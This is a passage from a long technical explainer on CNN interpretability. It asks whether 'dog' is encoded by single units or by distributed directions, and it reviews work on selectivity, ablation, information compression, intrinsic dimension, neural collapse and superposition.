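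### What the fitted direction for "dog" responds to

For many pictures of dogs, the best single unit in AlexNet's fifth layer had an IoU of zero. Fong and Vedaldi attribute this mostly to the unit never exceeding its threshold. To avoid showing only flattering examples, they sorted the pictures that scored above zero and automatically selected one from each tenth of the range. The combination of units marked a sensible region in most of the selected pictures, even near the bottom of the range, while the single unit did so only in the higher-scoring ones.

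Part of this gap comes from the threshold. Each unit exceeds its threshold at only 0.5 percent of positions, and AlexNet's fifth layer has 13 × 13 = 169 positions, so a unit exceeds its threshold at fewer than one position per picture on average. A unit that responds moderately to a dog is counted as not responding. Together, the 256 units exceed their thresholds about 216 times per picture, so a combination can use far more responses than a single unit can. The threshold cannot account for the whole advantage, because the classification task has no threshold and combinations usually did at least as well as single units there.

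The fitted weights also show which concepts the network represents in similar ways. Fong and Vedaldi measured the cosine between pairs of directions, which is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. In segmentation, the nearest concepts to "dog" were "cat" (0.81), "horse" (0.73), "muzzle" (0.73), "ear" (0.72) and "tail" (0.72). A cosine of 0.81 corresponds to an angle of 36 degrees, so the "dog" direction would also respond strongly to cats.

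The training procedure probably explains this. The segmentation weights for "dog" come only from pictures that contain a dog, so they have to separate the dog from the sofa behind it but rarely from a cat. A general direction for furry animals would do this well. The classification weights must separate pictures with dogs from pictures without them, including pictures of cats. For these weights, the concepts nearest to "dog" were "muzzle" (0.73), "paw" (0.65), "tail" (0.52), "nose" (0.47) and "torso" (0.44), none of which is another animal. Two directions labelled "dog" can therefore respond to different things, depending on what the researcher trained them to distinguish.

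Fitted directions still rely on good single units. In the fifth layer, for 82 percent of the concepts, units with higher IoU scores also tended to have larger positive weights in the combination. A combination for "dog" gives the most weight to the units that Network Dissection would label dog detectors and adds others that respond to the dogs they miss.

### Whether a dog unit responds only to dogs

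Many units are the best match for several concepts. Fong and Vedaldi describe unit 66 in AlexNet's fifth layer, which responds to the torsos of sheep, horses and cows. The unit is not specific to any one of the three animals, though "animal torso" may be a good feature in itself. Other units are not the best match for any concept.

How exclusive a unit seems also depends on the measure. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, applied several measures to the same units of AlexNet, using the 721,536 ImageNet photographs that it labelled correctly. One measure, class selectivity, comes from Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. It compares the unit's mean response to its favourite class, μ₁, with its mean response to all the others, μ₂:

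selectivity = (μ₁ − μ₂) / (μ₁ + μ₂).

The index is 0 if the unit's average response is the same for every class and 1 if the unit responds to only one class. The table shows how unit 1199 in the first fully connected layer scored as a detector of monarch butterflies.

| Measure | What it compares | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Share of monarchs among the 60 photographs that activate the unit most | 0.98 |
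| Class selectivity | Mean response to monarchs against mean response to other classes | 0.92 |
| Informedness | Share of monarchs above the best threshold, minus share of other photographs above it | 0.82 |
| Recall in the top 60 | Share of all monarchs that are among those 60 photographs | 0.05 |

The unit detects monarch butterflies much less reliably than its top 60 photographs alone would suggest. Of those 60, 59 showed monarchs, but the full set contained 1,241 monarchs, and 72 of them did not activate the unit at all. Gale and colleagues report that more than 99 percent of the photographs above the threshold with the best informedness showed something other than a monarch. They conclude that AlexNet's hidden layers contain no object detectors.

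That last figure is due in large part to how rare monarchs are. A unit that exceeded its threshold for 95 percent of the monarchs and 5 percent of other photographs would find 1,179 monarchs, but it would also respond to about 36,000 of the other 720,295 photographs, so 97 percent of its responses would be false alarms. If a dog unit had the same two rates, and dogs made up 11.8 percent of the photographs in line with their share of the classes, only 28 percent of its responses would be false alarms. A unit for a single breed can therefore have a much higher proportion of false alarms than a unit for dogs in general, even if both are equally good detectors.

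Gale and colleagues' results show a related problem with unit 183 in the fifth convolutional layer, a possible dog unit. People described the images generated to excite it as dogs, and the photograph that activated it most showed a flat-coated retriever. Yet the class with the highest mean response was "monitor", the computer screen. A class can have the highest mean if it excites the unit moderately in nearly every photograph, even if the strongest responses are all to dogs. However, only 4.3 percent of the units in this layer had generated images that at least 80 percent of participants said had an object, animal or place in common.

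Class selectivity is also lower for a unit that represents "dog" than for one that represents a single breed. Suppose a unit responds with 1 to every dog and 0 to everything else. Its mean response to any one breed is 1. Of the other 999 classes, 117 are also dog breeds, so its mean response to those 999 classes is 117/999 = 0.117, and its selectivity is 0.883/1.117 = 0.79. A unit that responds only to beagles has a selectivity of 1. Morcos and colleagues note that they measured selectivity for classes, not features, and that their results may not carry over to features.

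### What happens when researchers remove units

Morcos and colleagues also tested whether selective units matter by setting one unit at a time to zero and measuring the damage to the network. In a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, removing highly selective units did no more damage than removing unselective ones. In an 11-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, removing more selective units tended to do less damage, with a rank correlation of −0.43 between selectivity and damage. That relationship came mostly from the early layers, and they found none in the later layers, where a dog unit would be. They warned that studying the most selective units could mislead researchers about how a network works.

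In their other experiments, networks that had memorised photographs with shuffled labels lost accuracy faster as units were removed than networks trained on the true labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labelled CIFAR-10 pictures, the five that did best on new pictures lost less accuracy when units were removed than the five that did worst. A network that learns something general about dogs seems to depend less on any one unit than a network that memorises individual pictures.

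However, overall accuracy is a poor test of whether the network depends on a unit for one concept. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* also measured accuracy for each class. In an AlexNet trained to label 365 kinds of place, removing a unit that responds to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 percentage points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a waterfall unit lowered accuracy on the class "waterfall" by 50 points. A loss of that size in one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.14 points, because it is averaged over 365 classes.

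The two studies therefore agree on the facts. The second study also found that the more selective a unit was, the less its removal tended to reduce overall accuracy. But removing a more selective unit tended to cause a larger drop in accuracy on the class it affected most. For over half the units in the fifth convolutional layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

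Choosing the largest of 365 losses exaggerates the effect, because with 200 test photographs per class, some class will lose a few points by chance. To control for this, the researchers rotated the activation vector, removed random directions instead of units, and rotated it back. Removing a random direction caused smaller losses in the worst-affected class than removing a unit, so chance does not explain the specialisation. Dropout, a training method that switches off random units at each step, greatly reduced the specialisation when applied to the fifth layer. A network trained this way cannot rely on any one unit, and it spreads the information about each class over many.

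Removing several units does far more damage. In the same AlexNet, removing the five units that matter most to a class lowered accuracy on that class by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units had almost no effect. In the VGG-16 trained on scenes, Bau and colleagues tested how well the network separated each class from all the others, where guessing would score 50 percent. The table shows how removing units from the last convolutional layer, which has 512, changed the score for "ski resort".

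| Units removed | Accuracy on "ski resort" | Accuracy over all 365 classes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| The 4 most important | 64.0 | – |
| The 20 most important | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| All but the 20 most important | 77.7 | 2.1 |

The four most important units for one scene responded to snow, mountains, houses and trees. Feucht and Bau report that removing the snow unit alone lowered accuracy by 9 to 10 percent. The other scenes gave similar results. Removing a class's 20 most important units reduced its accuracy to 53.0 percent on average, while removing the other 492 lowered it by only 3.6 points. About 4 percent of the layer's units were therefore both necessary and nearly sufficient for recognizing each class.

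But a ski resort combines several objects, so 20 is the number of units the label depends on, not the number that represent snow. The corresponding result for ImageNet would be the number of units that "beagle" depends on, which may include units for ears, coat colours and dogs in general.

### Copies, and networks trained without selective units

Removing one unit at a time can make a concept look unimportant when the network has several copies of it. This could easily happen with dogs, since Zhou and colleagues found 15 dog units in a single layer of AlexNet. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes an experiment by Amjad and colleagues that supports this concern. Removing single units gave the same result as in Morcos's study, but removing many units together suggested that selectivity is mildly beneficial.

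Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, point out a deeper limit of ablation. It shows what happens when a network loses a unit that was there throughout training, but a network trained under other conditions might have managed without such a unit. To find out, they added selectivity to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = classification error − α × mean selectivity of the units.

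A negative α discourages selective units and a positive α encourages them. Leavitt and Morcos exempted the output layer, because its units have to be selective. In a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, where "dog" is one of the ten classes, they cut the mean selectivity by a factor of 2.5 without losing accuracy. Cutting it by a factor of about 20, nearly to zero, lowered accuracy by only about 2 percent. Reducing selectivity made an 18-layer ResNet trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet, over 2 percent more accurate. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy in every network they tried.

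So a network can recognise dogs almost as well without highly selective dog units. "Dog" may still be readable from single units, because a unit with low selectivity can separate dogs from everything else. If a unit's response is always close to 5.5 for dogs and close to 5.0 for everything else, its selectivity is only 0.5/10.5, or about 0.05, yet a threshold of 5.25 separates the two perfectly. Leavitt and Morcos also checked whether the selectivity had simply moved from single units to directions across them. The most selective directions they could find had become less selective too, which suggests that it had not.

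Selective units may still help a network to learn. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that they matter during the first passes through the training photographs. If so, a dog unit in a finished network could be partly left over from early training, when a simple signal for dogs was useful and the network could not yet tell the breeds apart well.

### Whether people find directions easier to understand

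Even if a network uses directions, single units might be easier for people to interpret. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2024), in *Local vs Distributed Representations*, tested this on ResNet-50 in three online experiments with 560 participants in total. They chose 80 units from across the network. For each, they took the 300 photographs that activated it most and used non-negative matrix factorisation to decompose its layer's activations into ten directions. This method resembles a sparse autoencoder but allows no negative numbers anywhere. They then kept the direction that was most often the strongest in those photographs.

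In each trial, a participant saw nine photographs that strongly activated the unit or direction and nine that barely activated it. The participant then chose which of two further photographs belonged with the strongly activating ones. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Experiment | Single units, percent correct | Directions, percent correct |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 78.8 | 83.5 |
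| Photographs of similar things on both sides | 76.2 | 85.1 |
| Photographs and generated images | 74.1 | 80.0 |

In the second experiment, Colin and colleagues looked for weakly activating photographs from the same ImageNet classes as the strongly activating ones, or from related classes. If the strongly activating photographs all show dogs and the others all show buildings, anyone can choose correctly without knowing whether the unit responds to dogs, fur or snouts. They could not always find close matches. The gap between units and directions was larger than in the first experiment, but the difference was not significant.

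In all three experiments, the advantage of directions grew with depth, so it should be largest in the layers where we would look for "dog". Colin and colleagues also removed the units and directions from the network and measured how far the class score fell. Removing a direction lowered the score more than removing a unit, except in the first of the network's four blocks. This is partly expected, because a direction fitted to the layer's strongest common pattern accounts for more of the activation vector than one unit does.

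People scored 5 to 9 percentage points higher with directions than with single units, but they did well with single units too. The task measures whether a set of photographs looks coherent, and Colin and colleagues stress that this is not the same as understanding what the photographs have in common. A participant could sort pictures of dogs correctly by their fur while believing that the direction responded to faces.

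### Tests that would settle each question

To test whether "dog" is readable from one unit, one can train a probe on only k units to separate the 118 breeds from everything else, including wolves and cats. Feucht and Bau describe such k-sparse probes in work on language models, where setting k to 1 identifies single units that represent a feature. The units should be selected using one set of photographs and the probe's accuracy measured on another. If one unit does nearly as well as all 2,048 in ResNet-50's last layer, the concept is readable from a single unit. If accuracy keeps rising up to 30 or 50 units, as earlier results suggest it would in AlexNet, a direction describes the concept better.

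Testing whether a unit responds only to dogs requires photographs from its whole range of responses, since the top 60 can all show dogs when the next thousand do not. People would record what the photographs show at each level of activation, and the results would state what share of the whole collection contains dogs. The photographs should also include fur coats and porcelain dogs, to separate the animal from its texture. The fitted direction needs the same test, because the segmentation direction for "dog" in *Net2Vec* lay close to the one for "cat".

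Whether the network needs the unit is harder to measure, because removing it can leave accuracy on breeds unchanged. Suppose that a photograph gives "beagle" a score of 9, "basset" 7 and "tabby cat" 3, and that a general dog unit adds 4 to the score of every dog breed. Without the unit, the scores are 5, 3 and 3, so the network still answers "beagle" although it has lost its dog signal. A better measure is the total probability that the network gives to the 118 breeds before and after the unit is removed, in photographs with and without dogs. The experiment should remove dog units one at a time and then in growing groups, since several may carry the same signal, and compare the damage with that from removing random units of similar activity. Testing whether any network needs such units would require training new networks with a penalty on responses that distinguish dogs from other things,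 then checking whether they still recognise dogs.

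## In what sense do later layers compress the image?

A later layer of a convolutional network could compress an image in four ways. It could hold less information about the image, its activations could vary along fewer dimensions, its representations of pictures of the same class could become more alike, or it could store more features than it has units. Knowing the number of values in the layer isn't enough to tell whether any of these happens.

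A layer can shrink some differences between images without losing information or reducing the number of dimensions along which its activations vary. Suppose that photographs of beagles differ only in ear length and brightness, that one unit measures ear length and another measures brightness, and that the next layer divides only the brightness value by 1,000. This loses no information, because multiplying by 1,000 recovers the original value, and the activations still vary along two dimensions. But the differences due to brightness have almost vanished, so photographs of two beagles with equally long ears now have nearly the same activation vector.

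There is good evidence that in networks that label photographs, single units lose information about particular properties of the image, and that representations of images in the same class become more alike near the end of the network. The evidence that later layers lose information in general is weak, and the usual measurements of dimension probably measure something else. It is not yet known whether the layers of these networks represent more features than they have units.

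### Total information

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) made the best-known claim that layers discard information, in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*. They started from the information bottleneck, the principle that a good description T of an input X keeps what helps to predict the label Y and drops the rest. It minimises

I(X; T) − β I(T; Y),

where β sets how much the label matters and I is mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another:

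I(X; T) = H(T) − H(T | X).

H(T) is the entropy of T, the average number of bits needed to specify its value. H(T | X) is the average number still needed once X is known.

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby trained small networks on 12-bit inputs and tracked how much information each layer held about the input and the label. They reported that the layers gained information about the label in a short first phase, then lost information about the input in a second phase that took up most of the training. They credited this loss for the networks' success on new inputs.

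A trained network normally gives the same activations every time it processes the same image, so H(T | X) is zero and the mutual information equals H(T). Suppose the network receives one of ImageNet's 1,281,167 training photographs, each equally likely, and no two of them produce exactly the same activation vector in a layer. That layer then holds log₂(1,281,167) = 20.3 bits about which photograph the network received. This is true of both the first layer and the last, so mutual information cannot distinguish them.

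If the images vary continuously, the information a layer's activations carry about them is usually infinite. A number between 0 and 1 carries about 10 bits when rounded to one of 1,000 intervals and about 20 bits when rounded to one of a million, and the intervals can always be made finer. To get a finite result, a researcher has to add noise or round the activations, and the result then depends on the amount of noise or the coarseness of the rounding.

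Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby used tanh units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1, and rounded the outputs by dividing that range into 30 equal intervals. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, showed that this combination largely produced the compression. Suppose a unit receives the inputs 2 and 3 through a weight of 0.5. Its outputs are tanh(1) = 0.76 and tanh(1.5) = 0.91, which fall into different intervals. If training raises the weight to 1, the outputs become 0.96 and 0.995, which fall into the same interval and so count as lost information. The two outputs still differ, however, and the next layer can use the difference. With ReLU in place of tanh, the outputs would go from 1 and 1.5 to 2 and 3, which are easier to tell apart.

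Saxe and colleagues found no such compression phase in networks with ReLU, the activation function used in nearly all the networks that researchers have searched for dog units. They also found that some networks did well on new data without compressing, while others compressed and did badly. The original idea did hold up in part, because hidden layers lost information about parts of the input that were irrelevant to the task, even if their total information about the input kept rising.

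### Networks that keep everything until the read-out

A network can label photographs well without losing any information before its final steps. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018) built one in *i-RevNet*. In simplified form, each block divides its units into two groups, a and b, and computes

a′ = b

b′ = a + F(b),

where F is an ordinary stack of convolutions and ReLUs. Anyone who has a′ and b′ can recover the input, because b = a′ and a = b′ − F(a′). For example, let a = 3, b = 5 and F(b) = relu(b − 1). The block outputs 5 and 3 + 4 = 7. Going backwards, b is 5, F(5) is 4, and a is 7 − 4 = 3. F itself may discard as much as it likes, since the block always passes on b unchanged. Where an ordinary network would shrink its maps by pooling, the i-RevNet moves neighbouring positions into additional channels.

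On ImageNet, the i-RevNet was about as accurate as a comparable ResNet. Its activations just before the final averaging and read-out still contained enough information to reconstruct the whole photograph, including the lawn behind the dog. Ordinary networks discard information along the way, through ReLU and max pooling, but since the i-RevNet works without doing so, recognition cannot depend on this loss. Jacobsen and colleagues suggest that the layers help by rearranging the activations, which contract with depth and become easier to separate by class with a weighted sum.

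The result also means that recovering the lawn from a late layer shows only that the layer still holds enough information to determine the lawn. The read-out may give that information no weight.

### Which properties single units lose

Measuring a unit's information about one property of the image avoids the infinite totals. Muratore, Tafazoli and colleagues (2022) did this for VGG-16 in *Prune and distill*. They chose 250 units at random from each convolutional layer and from the fully connected layers, and recorded their activations for 1,500 ImageNet photographs. For the part of each photograph inside a unit's receptive field, they computed the average brightness, the contrast, the orientation of the strongest edge, and, as a proxy for a corner, the orientations of the two strongest edges. They then divided the mutual information between the activation and each property by the property's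 entropy. The resulting score is 1 if the activation determines the property and 0 if the two are independent.

| Property | Where units of the trained network reveal most | What happens in later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | First layer, though far less than in an untrained network | Falls steadily |
| Contrast | Third convolutional layer | Falls sharply, to below the untrained network |
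| Edge orientation | Fifth convolutional layer | Falls sharply, to below the untrained network |
| Corner | Fifth convolutional layer | Falls more gradually |
| Category of the photograph | Fully connected layers | – |

The network loses brightness information early because an edge filter gives 0 on any evenly lit patch. Muratore and colleagues found that the positive and negative weights in the trained first layer tended to balance, while the weights in random 3×3 filters often mostly shared a sign, so those filters responded to the amount of light.

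To check whether later layers lose these properties merely because receptive fields grow, the researchers built hybrid networks with trained weights up to some layer and random weights after it. Information about contrast kept growing through the random convolutional layers, so training causes the fall in the normal network. Information about edge orientation dropped a good deal even when all the layers after the fifth were random, but it stayed well above the level in the fully trained network, so training causes only part of that loss.

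These measurements also involve rounding into 20 intervals, but the rounding is the same for the trained and untrained networks. A more serious limit is that they concern one unit at a time. The difference between two units can reveal a property that neither shows clearly alone, as with the pair of units that together separate cars from dogs, so a late layer may still represent brightness along a direction. The results do support the conclusion that a unit near the end of VGG-16, including any that responds to dogs, depends much less on lighting and simple edges than one in the early layers.

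In VGG-16, information about the category stayed low for about half of the network's depth, rose through the last convolutional layers and then jumped in the fully connected ones. The accuracy of linear probes followed a similar pattern. Muratore and colleagues trained the probes to distinguish ten ImageNet categories using the activations of 100 units, and up to the middle of the network the probes worked about equally well whether the network's weights were trained or random. So in the first half of the network, training substantially changes which edges and contrasts the units respond to but does very little to make the categories easier to distinguish.

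### Counting dimensions

Photographs of a mug on a turntable, taken under constant light, differ only in the angle of the mug. Their activation vectors lie on a curve, which has an intrinsic dimension of 1 even in a layer with 100,000 units. If the light also varies, they lie on a surface of dimension 2.

To estimate this number for real layers, Ansuini, Laio and colleagues (2019), in *Intrinsic dimension of data representations in deep neural networks*, used a method called TwoNN. For each image, it finds the two other images with the most similar activation vectors and divides the distance to the second by the distance to the first. Call this ratio μ. If the points lie evenly on a surface of dimension d, the probability that μ exceeds some value m is m⁻ᵈ. On a line, the second neighbour is more than twice as far away as the first for half of the points. In ten dimensions, this happens for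 one point in 1,024. The estimate from N points is

d = N / (ln μ₁ + ln μ₂ + … + ln μ_N).

With ratios of 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.5, the logarithms add up to 0.95, and the estimate is 4/0.95 = 4.2.

Ansuini and colleagues applied the method to 14 networks trained on ImageNet, including AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, using 500 photographs from each of the seven largest categories. In the VGG and ResNet families, the estimated dimension rose to a peak of 100 to 120 about 20 to 40 percent of the way through the network, then fell towards the output, where it was often around ten. For the last hidden layer, they also used about 2,000 training photographs from all categories, and the estimates ranged from about 12 for ResNet-152 to about 25 for AlexNet, in layers with 512 to 4,096 units.

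The networks with the lowest dimension in that layer also made the fewest errors on new photographs. The correlation between dimension and error rate was 0.94 across all the networks and 0.99 among the five ResNets. The networks also differ in depth, size and design, so the correlation does not show that a low dimension causes accuracy.

Two controls link the fall to learning patterns that generalise. In a VGG-16 with random weights, the estimate hardly changed from layer to layer, so training both raises it in the middle of the network and lowers it at the end. Ansuini and colleagues also trained a small network on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with shuffled labels, which it could only memorise. The estimate then rose in the second half of the network, almost to the number of output units. They considered their results consistent with the compression that Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby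 had reported, although a dimension estimate does not measure information in bits.

Activations with a low intrinsic dimension can still spread across many directions. A ring, for example, has a dimension of 1 but spans two directions. In the last hidden layer of VGG-16, the estimated intrinsic dimension was about 18, but it took about 200 directions to cover 90 percent of the variance. The activations therefore lie on a strongly curved surface, and its 18 coordinates need not correspond to features that a linear read-out could use.

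### Why the dimension seems to rise

The rise in dimension is odd, since the early layers compute everything from the pixels. Ansuini and colleagues attribute the rise to brightness and similar properties, which vary a lot in photographs but have nothing to do with the label. To test this, they chose a random amount of light for each MNIST picture and added it to every pixel. When the amounts were large, the estimated dimension of the pictures fell from about 13 to about 3. A network trained on these pictures still labelled about 98 percent of new ones correctly, and the estimated dimension now rose in the early layers, which it had not done with the original digits. The loss of brightness information in the first layer of VGG-16 fits this explanation well.

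Adding light does not remove the other ways in which digits differ, so the true dimension of the pictures cannot have dropped from 13 to 3. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) explains that when the number of points is limited and one coordinate is much larger than the rest, the points look like a line. For example, if 100 points are scattered over a square with sides of length 1, and the square is stretched into a strip 1,000 long, the points are about 10 apart along the strip. Its width of 1 then hardly affects which neighbours are closest, so the estimated dimension is close to 1 even though the strip is two-dimensional. When a later layer shrinks the long coordinate, the estimate rises, although the true dimension has not changed.

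*Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) proves that intrinsic dimension cannot rise from one layer to the next in ordinary networks. On a surface of dimension d, the share of all images within a small distance r of a point is proportional to rᵈ. If a layer never stretches a distance by more than a factor L, all images within r of a photograph before the layer are within Lr of it afterwards. The share within Lr after the layer is therefore at least as large as the share within r before it. As r shrinks, the share after the layer cannot fall faster than the share before it, so the dimension cannot be higher. Convolutions, ReLU, pooling, batch normalisation and the shortcuts in a ResNet all have such a limit L.

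The proof also covers the case where each class of photographs lies on its own surface. Even so, when Schulte and Rügamer repeated the measurement on ResNet-34 for separate ImageNet classes, the estimates rose for each one.

The method's weakness in high dimensions is part of the trouble. In d dimensions, the median ratio of the second neighbour's distance to the first's should be 2^(1/d), which puts the second neighbour about 7 percent further away in ten dimensions but only 0.7 percent further in a hundred. Ansuini and colleagues had warned that estimates above about 20 are lower bounds. If so, the proof implies that the photographs have at least 100 dimensions, because a layer with at least 100 can only come from images with at least 100. The low estimate for the pixels would then be the largest error in the curve.

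The impossible rise shows that the bias varies between layers, so the estimates are not reliable for comparing them. The later fall is consistent with the proof and could be real, but these estimates cannot establish it. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the curve instead reflects how evenly the variance is spread over the directions in a layer, which they measured with the entropy of the directions' shares of the variance. With two directions, the exponential of this entropy is 2 if each has half of the variance and 1.06 if one has 99 percent, although there are two dimensions in both cases. Across convolutional networks, transformers and language models, this entropy rose and fell much as the dimension estimates did.

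This explanation conflicts with an earlier result. When Ansuini and colleagues counted the directions that cover 90 percent of the variance, trained and random networks had similar profiles, although their TwoNN estimates clearly differed. The count and the entropy are computed from the same list of variances, but the count leaves out the last tenth of the variance, which the entropy includes. Comparing the entropy of trained and random convolutional networks would show whether this difference is enough to explain the conflict.

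For a concept such as "dog", the spread of variance may matter more than the true dimension. The layer that divides brightness by 1,000 keeps the dimension at two, but brightness then has almost no effect on a read-out with weights of ordinary size. The i-RevNet also keeps the same true dimension from the pixels to the last block, and this does not make it worse at recognising dogs. Its blocks limit stretching in both directions, and Schulte and Rügamer show that such a mapping leaves the dimension unchanged.

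### The same curve in the rat brain

Muratore and colleagues found a rise and fall in the visual cortex of rats as well. They used earlier recordings from anaesthetised rats shown ten objects in 38 views each, and applied TwoNN to the firing rates in four areas along the pathway that processes objects. The estimated dimension was lowest in the first area, V1, highest in the third, LI, and lower again in the fourth, LL. V1 remained the lowest and LI the highest however many neurons the researchers included. Earlier work had shown that neurons further along this pathway carry less information about brightness and contrast, as do units in later layers of VGG-16.

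The fall from LI to LL was much smaller than in networks. Muratore and colleagues point out that LL is not the end of the pathway, and that the four areas correspond only roughly to layers 5 to 8 of VGG-16. The last layers of a network are also specialised for one labelling task, which may be closer to what memory and decision areas do in an animal.

The proof that dimension cannot rise does not apply directly to these data, because the neurons recorded in one area are not a fixed function of those recorded in the previous area. But the estimator has the same weaknesses in rats as in networks, and the rat data covered only 380 images. It is safer to conclude that both systems first spread the differences between images over more directions and then concentrate them somewhat.

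### Variation within a class

Two photographs of beagles can differ in pose, light and background, none of which matters for the label. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020) found that these differences nearly disappear at the end of the network if training goes on long enough, in *Prevalence of neural collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*. They kept training VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks after the networks had learned to label practically all the training pictures correctly, and watched the activations that feed the linear read-out. Four things happened together:

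1. The activation vectors of each class closed in on their mean.
2. The class means, measured from the overall mean, became equally long and equally far apart.
3. The read-out's weight vector for each class lined up with that class's mean.
4. The network's answer became the class with the nearest mean.

With K classes, the largest angle that all pairs of means can share has a cosine of −1/(K − 1). For three classes, the cosine is −0.5, so the means point 120 degrees apart, in the same triangle as three features in two units. For ImageNet's thousand classes, the cosine is about −0.001, so the means are almost at right angles. This arrangement needs K − 1 = 999 dimensions, fewer than the 2,048 units at the end of ResNet-50.

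If collapse were complete, the beagle would be exactly as far from the basset as from the airliner, and nothing in the layer would mark the 118 dog breeds as related. A probe could still separate dogs from everything else perfectly. Let every class mean have length 1, and let v be the sum of the 118 breed means. The response v · h is then 1 − 117/999 = 0.88 for any breed and −118/999 = −0.12 for any other class, so a threshold of zero separates the two groups. But any 118 classes chosen at random would give the same two numbers, so a successful probe on a fully collapsed layer would be no evidence that the network had learned anything about dogs in general.

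In real networks, the classes don't shrink all the way to single points. Ordinary training on ImageNet usually ends before the network labels every training photograph correctly, and classes only tend towards collapse as training continues. If every class had shrunk to a single point in the networks that Ansuini and colleagues examined, the last hidden layer would have had a dimension of 0 instead of 12 to 25. These estimates are still compatible with a strong collapse, because TwoNN uses only the ratios between distances, and those stay the same when a cloud of points shrinks to a hundredth of its size.

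Papyan and colleagues' result concerns the last hidden layer and the training images. It does not imply that new photographs of beagles land equally close to the beagle mean, or that earlier layers look similar. In VGG-16, single units carry little information about the category until late in the network, so anything like collapse in the first half would be surprising. A general signal for dogs is therefore more likely to stand out somewhat before the end, where the network has begun to group the images but has not yet pushed all thousand classes equally far apart.

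### Packing more features than units

Superposition is compression in yet another sense, because it keeps more features by letting them interfere. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, propose a way to measure it. They train a sparse autoencoder on a layer and add up how active each dictionary entry is over many inputs. The share of entry i is

pᵢ = (total activity of entry i) / (total activity of all entries).

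The number of effective features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares,

F = exp(−p₁ ln p₁ − p₂ ln p₂ − …),

and the measure of superposition is F/N, where N is the number of units. A value above 1 means that the layer represents more effective features than it has units.

Suppose a layer has two units, and its autoencoder finds four features that account for 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8 of the activity. The entropy is 1/2 × 1 + 1/4 × 2 + 1/8 × 3 + 1/8 × 3 = 1.75 bits, so F = 2^1.75 = 3.36 and F/N = 1.68. If the four shares were equal, F would be 4 and F/N would be 2. If one feature had 97 percent of the activity and the others had 1 percent each, F would be 1.18 and F/N would be 0.59. The layer would then count as having no superposition, even though it stored four features in two units.

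Bereska and colleagues describe F as the smallest number of units that could carry the features without interference, but this cannot be literally true. Recovering the four independent features in the example exactly with weighted sums takes four units, however unequal their shares. The researchers also say that F is better for comparing networks than for counting features. To test it, they trained 100 toy models that squeezed 20 features into five units, and F correlated at 0.94 with a reference value from the models' own weights.

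They used the measure to test an idea from Elhage and colleagues about adversarial examples. If features interfere because they share units, an attacker could exploit the interference to change the network's answer. Adversarial training, in which the network learns from pictures altered to mislead it, should then reduce superposition. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it did so only in the early layers, which lost up to half of their effective features. The middle layers stayed about the same, and the deep layers gained up to four times as many. When the researchers cut the network to a quarter of its width, the deep layers no longer gained features and the early layers lost fewer.

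The effect of adversarial training depended on spare capacity in a similar way in smaller networks. It as much as doubled the number of effective features when the networks had two classes to tell apart, but lowered the number by up to 60 percent when they had ten. Bereska and colleagues conclude that adversarial training adds defensive features when a network has spare capacity and forces it to drop features when it does not. They list several patterns that this does not explain, such as cases in which mild adversarial training added features and stronger training removed them.

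These changes are relative to the same layer before adversarial training, so they do not show whether any layer had more features than units. However, the dictionaries had four entries per unit, and F cannot exceed the number of entries, so F/N could be at most 4. A deep layer whose effective features increased fourfold must therefore have started with a ratio of 1 or less. By this measure, the layers with the largest gains, which are also where one would look for a representation of dogs, had no superposition under ordinary training.

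CIFAR-10 has only ten classes, and a network that has to distinguish 118 dog breeds among a thousand classes may have much less spare capacity. The measure also inherits the faults of sparse autoencoders. In a separate test, F kept growing with the dictionary unless the penalty on activity was strong enough to make it level off. The measure also assumes that features are directions and that each contributes independently, which is doubtful for a dog's eyes, ears and fur.

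Even a reliable ratio would describe only the layer as a whole, and a low ratio would not rule out a unit that responds to both dogs and cars. Bereska and colleagues found that dropout reduced the number of effective features in small networks by up to half, though others have reported that it spreads features over several units. To find out whether "dog" shares its units with other concepts, we would need to check which other dictionary entries put large weights on the same units as the entries that respond to dogs.

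## How simple is "dog" once the features exist?

A concept is simple relative to a layer if it takes little further computation to get it from the layer's features, even if the features took a great deal of computation to produce. A network's linear read-out adds very little computation, since it only computes a class score as a weighted sum of the features and compares it with a threshold.

A two-pixel picture shows how a layer can reduce the remaining work. Let x₁ be the brightness of a dog and x₂ the brightness of the background, each either 0 or 1. The dog is visible in (1, 0) and (0, 1) and invisible in (0, 0) and (1, 1). No weighted sum w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is positive for both visible dogs and negative for both invisible ones, because adding the two conditions for the visible dogs gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0 and adding the two for the invisible ones gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b < 0. But if a layer first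 computes relu(x₁ − x₂) and relu(x₂ − x₁), as in the sketch of the dog-head circuit, the sum of its outputs is 1 for a visible dog and 0 for an invisible one. This makes "visible dog" a simple concept, although the layer has added no information.

### Reading a concept from a frozen layer

A linear probe measures whether the remaining work is this small. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, freeze a trained network, take the activation vector h of one layer, and train a classifier

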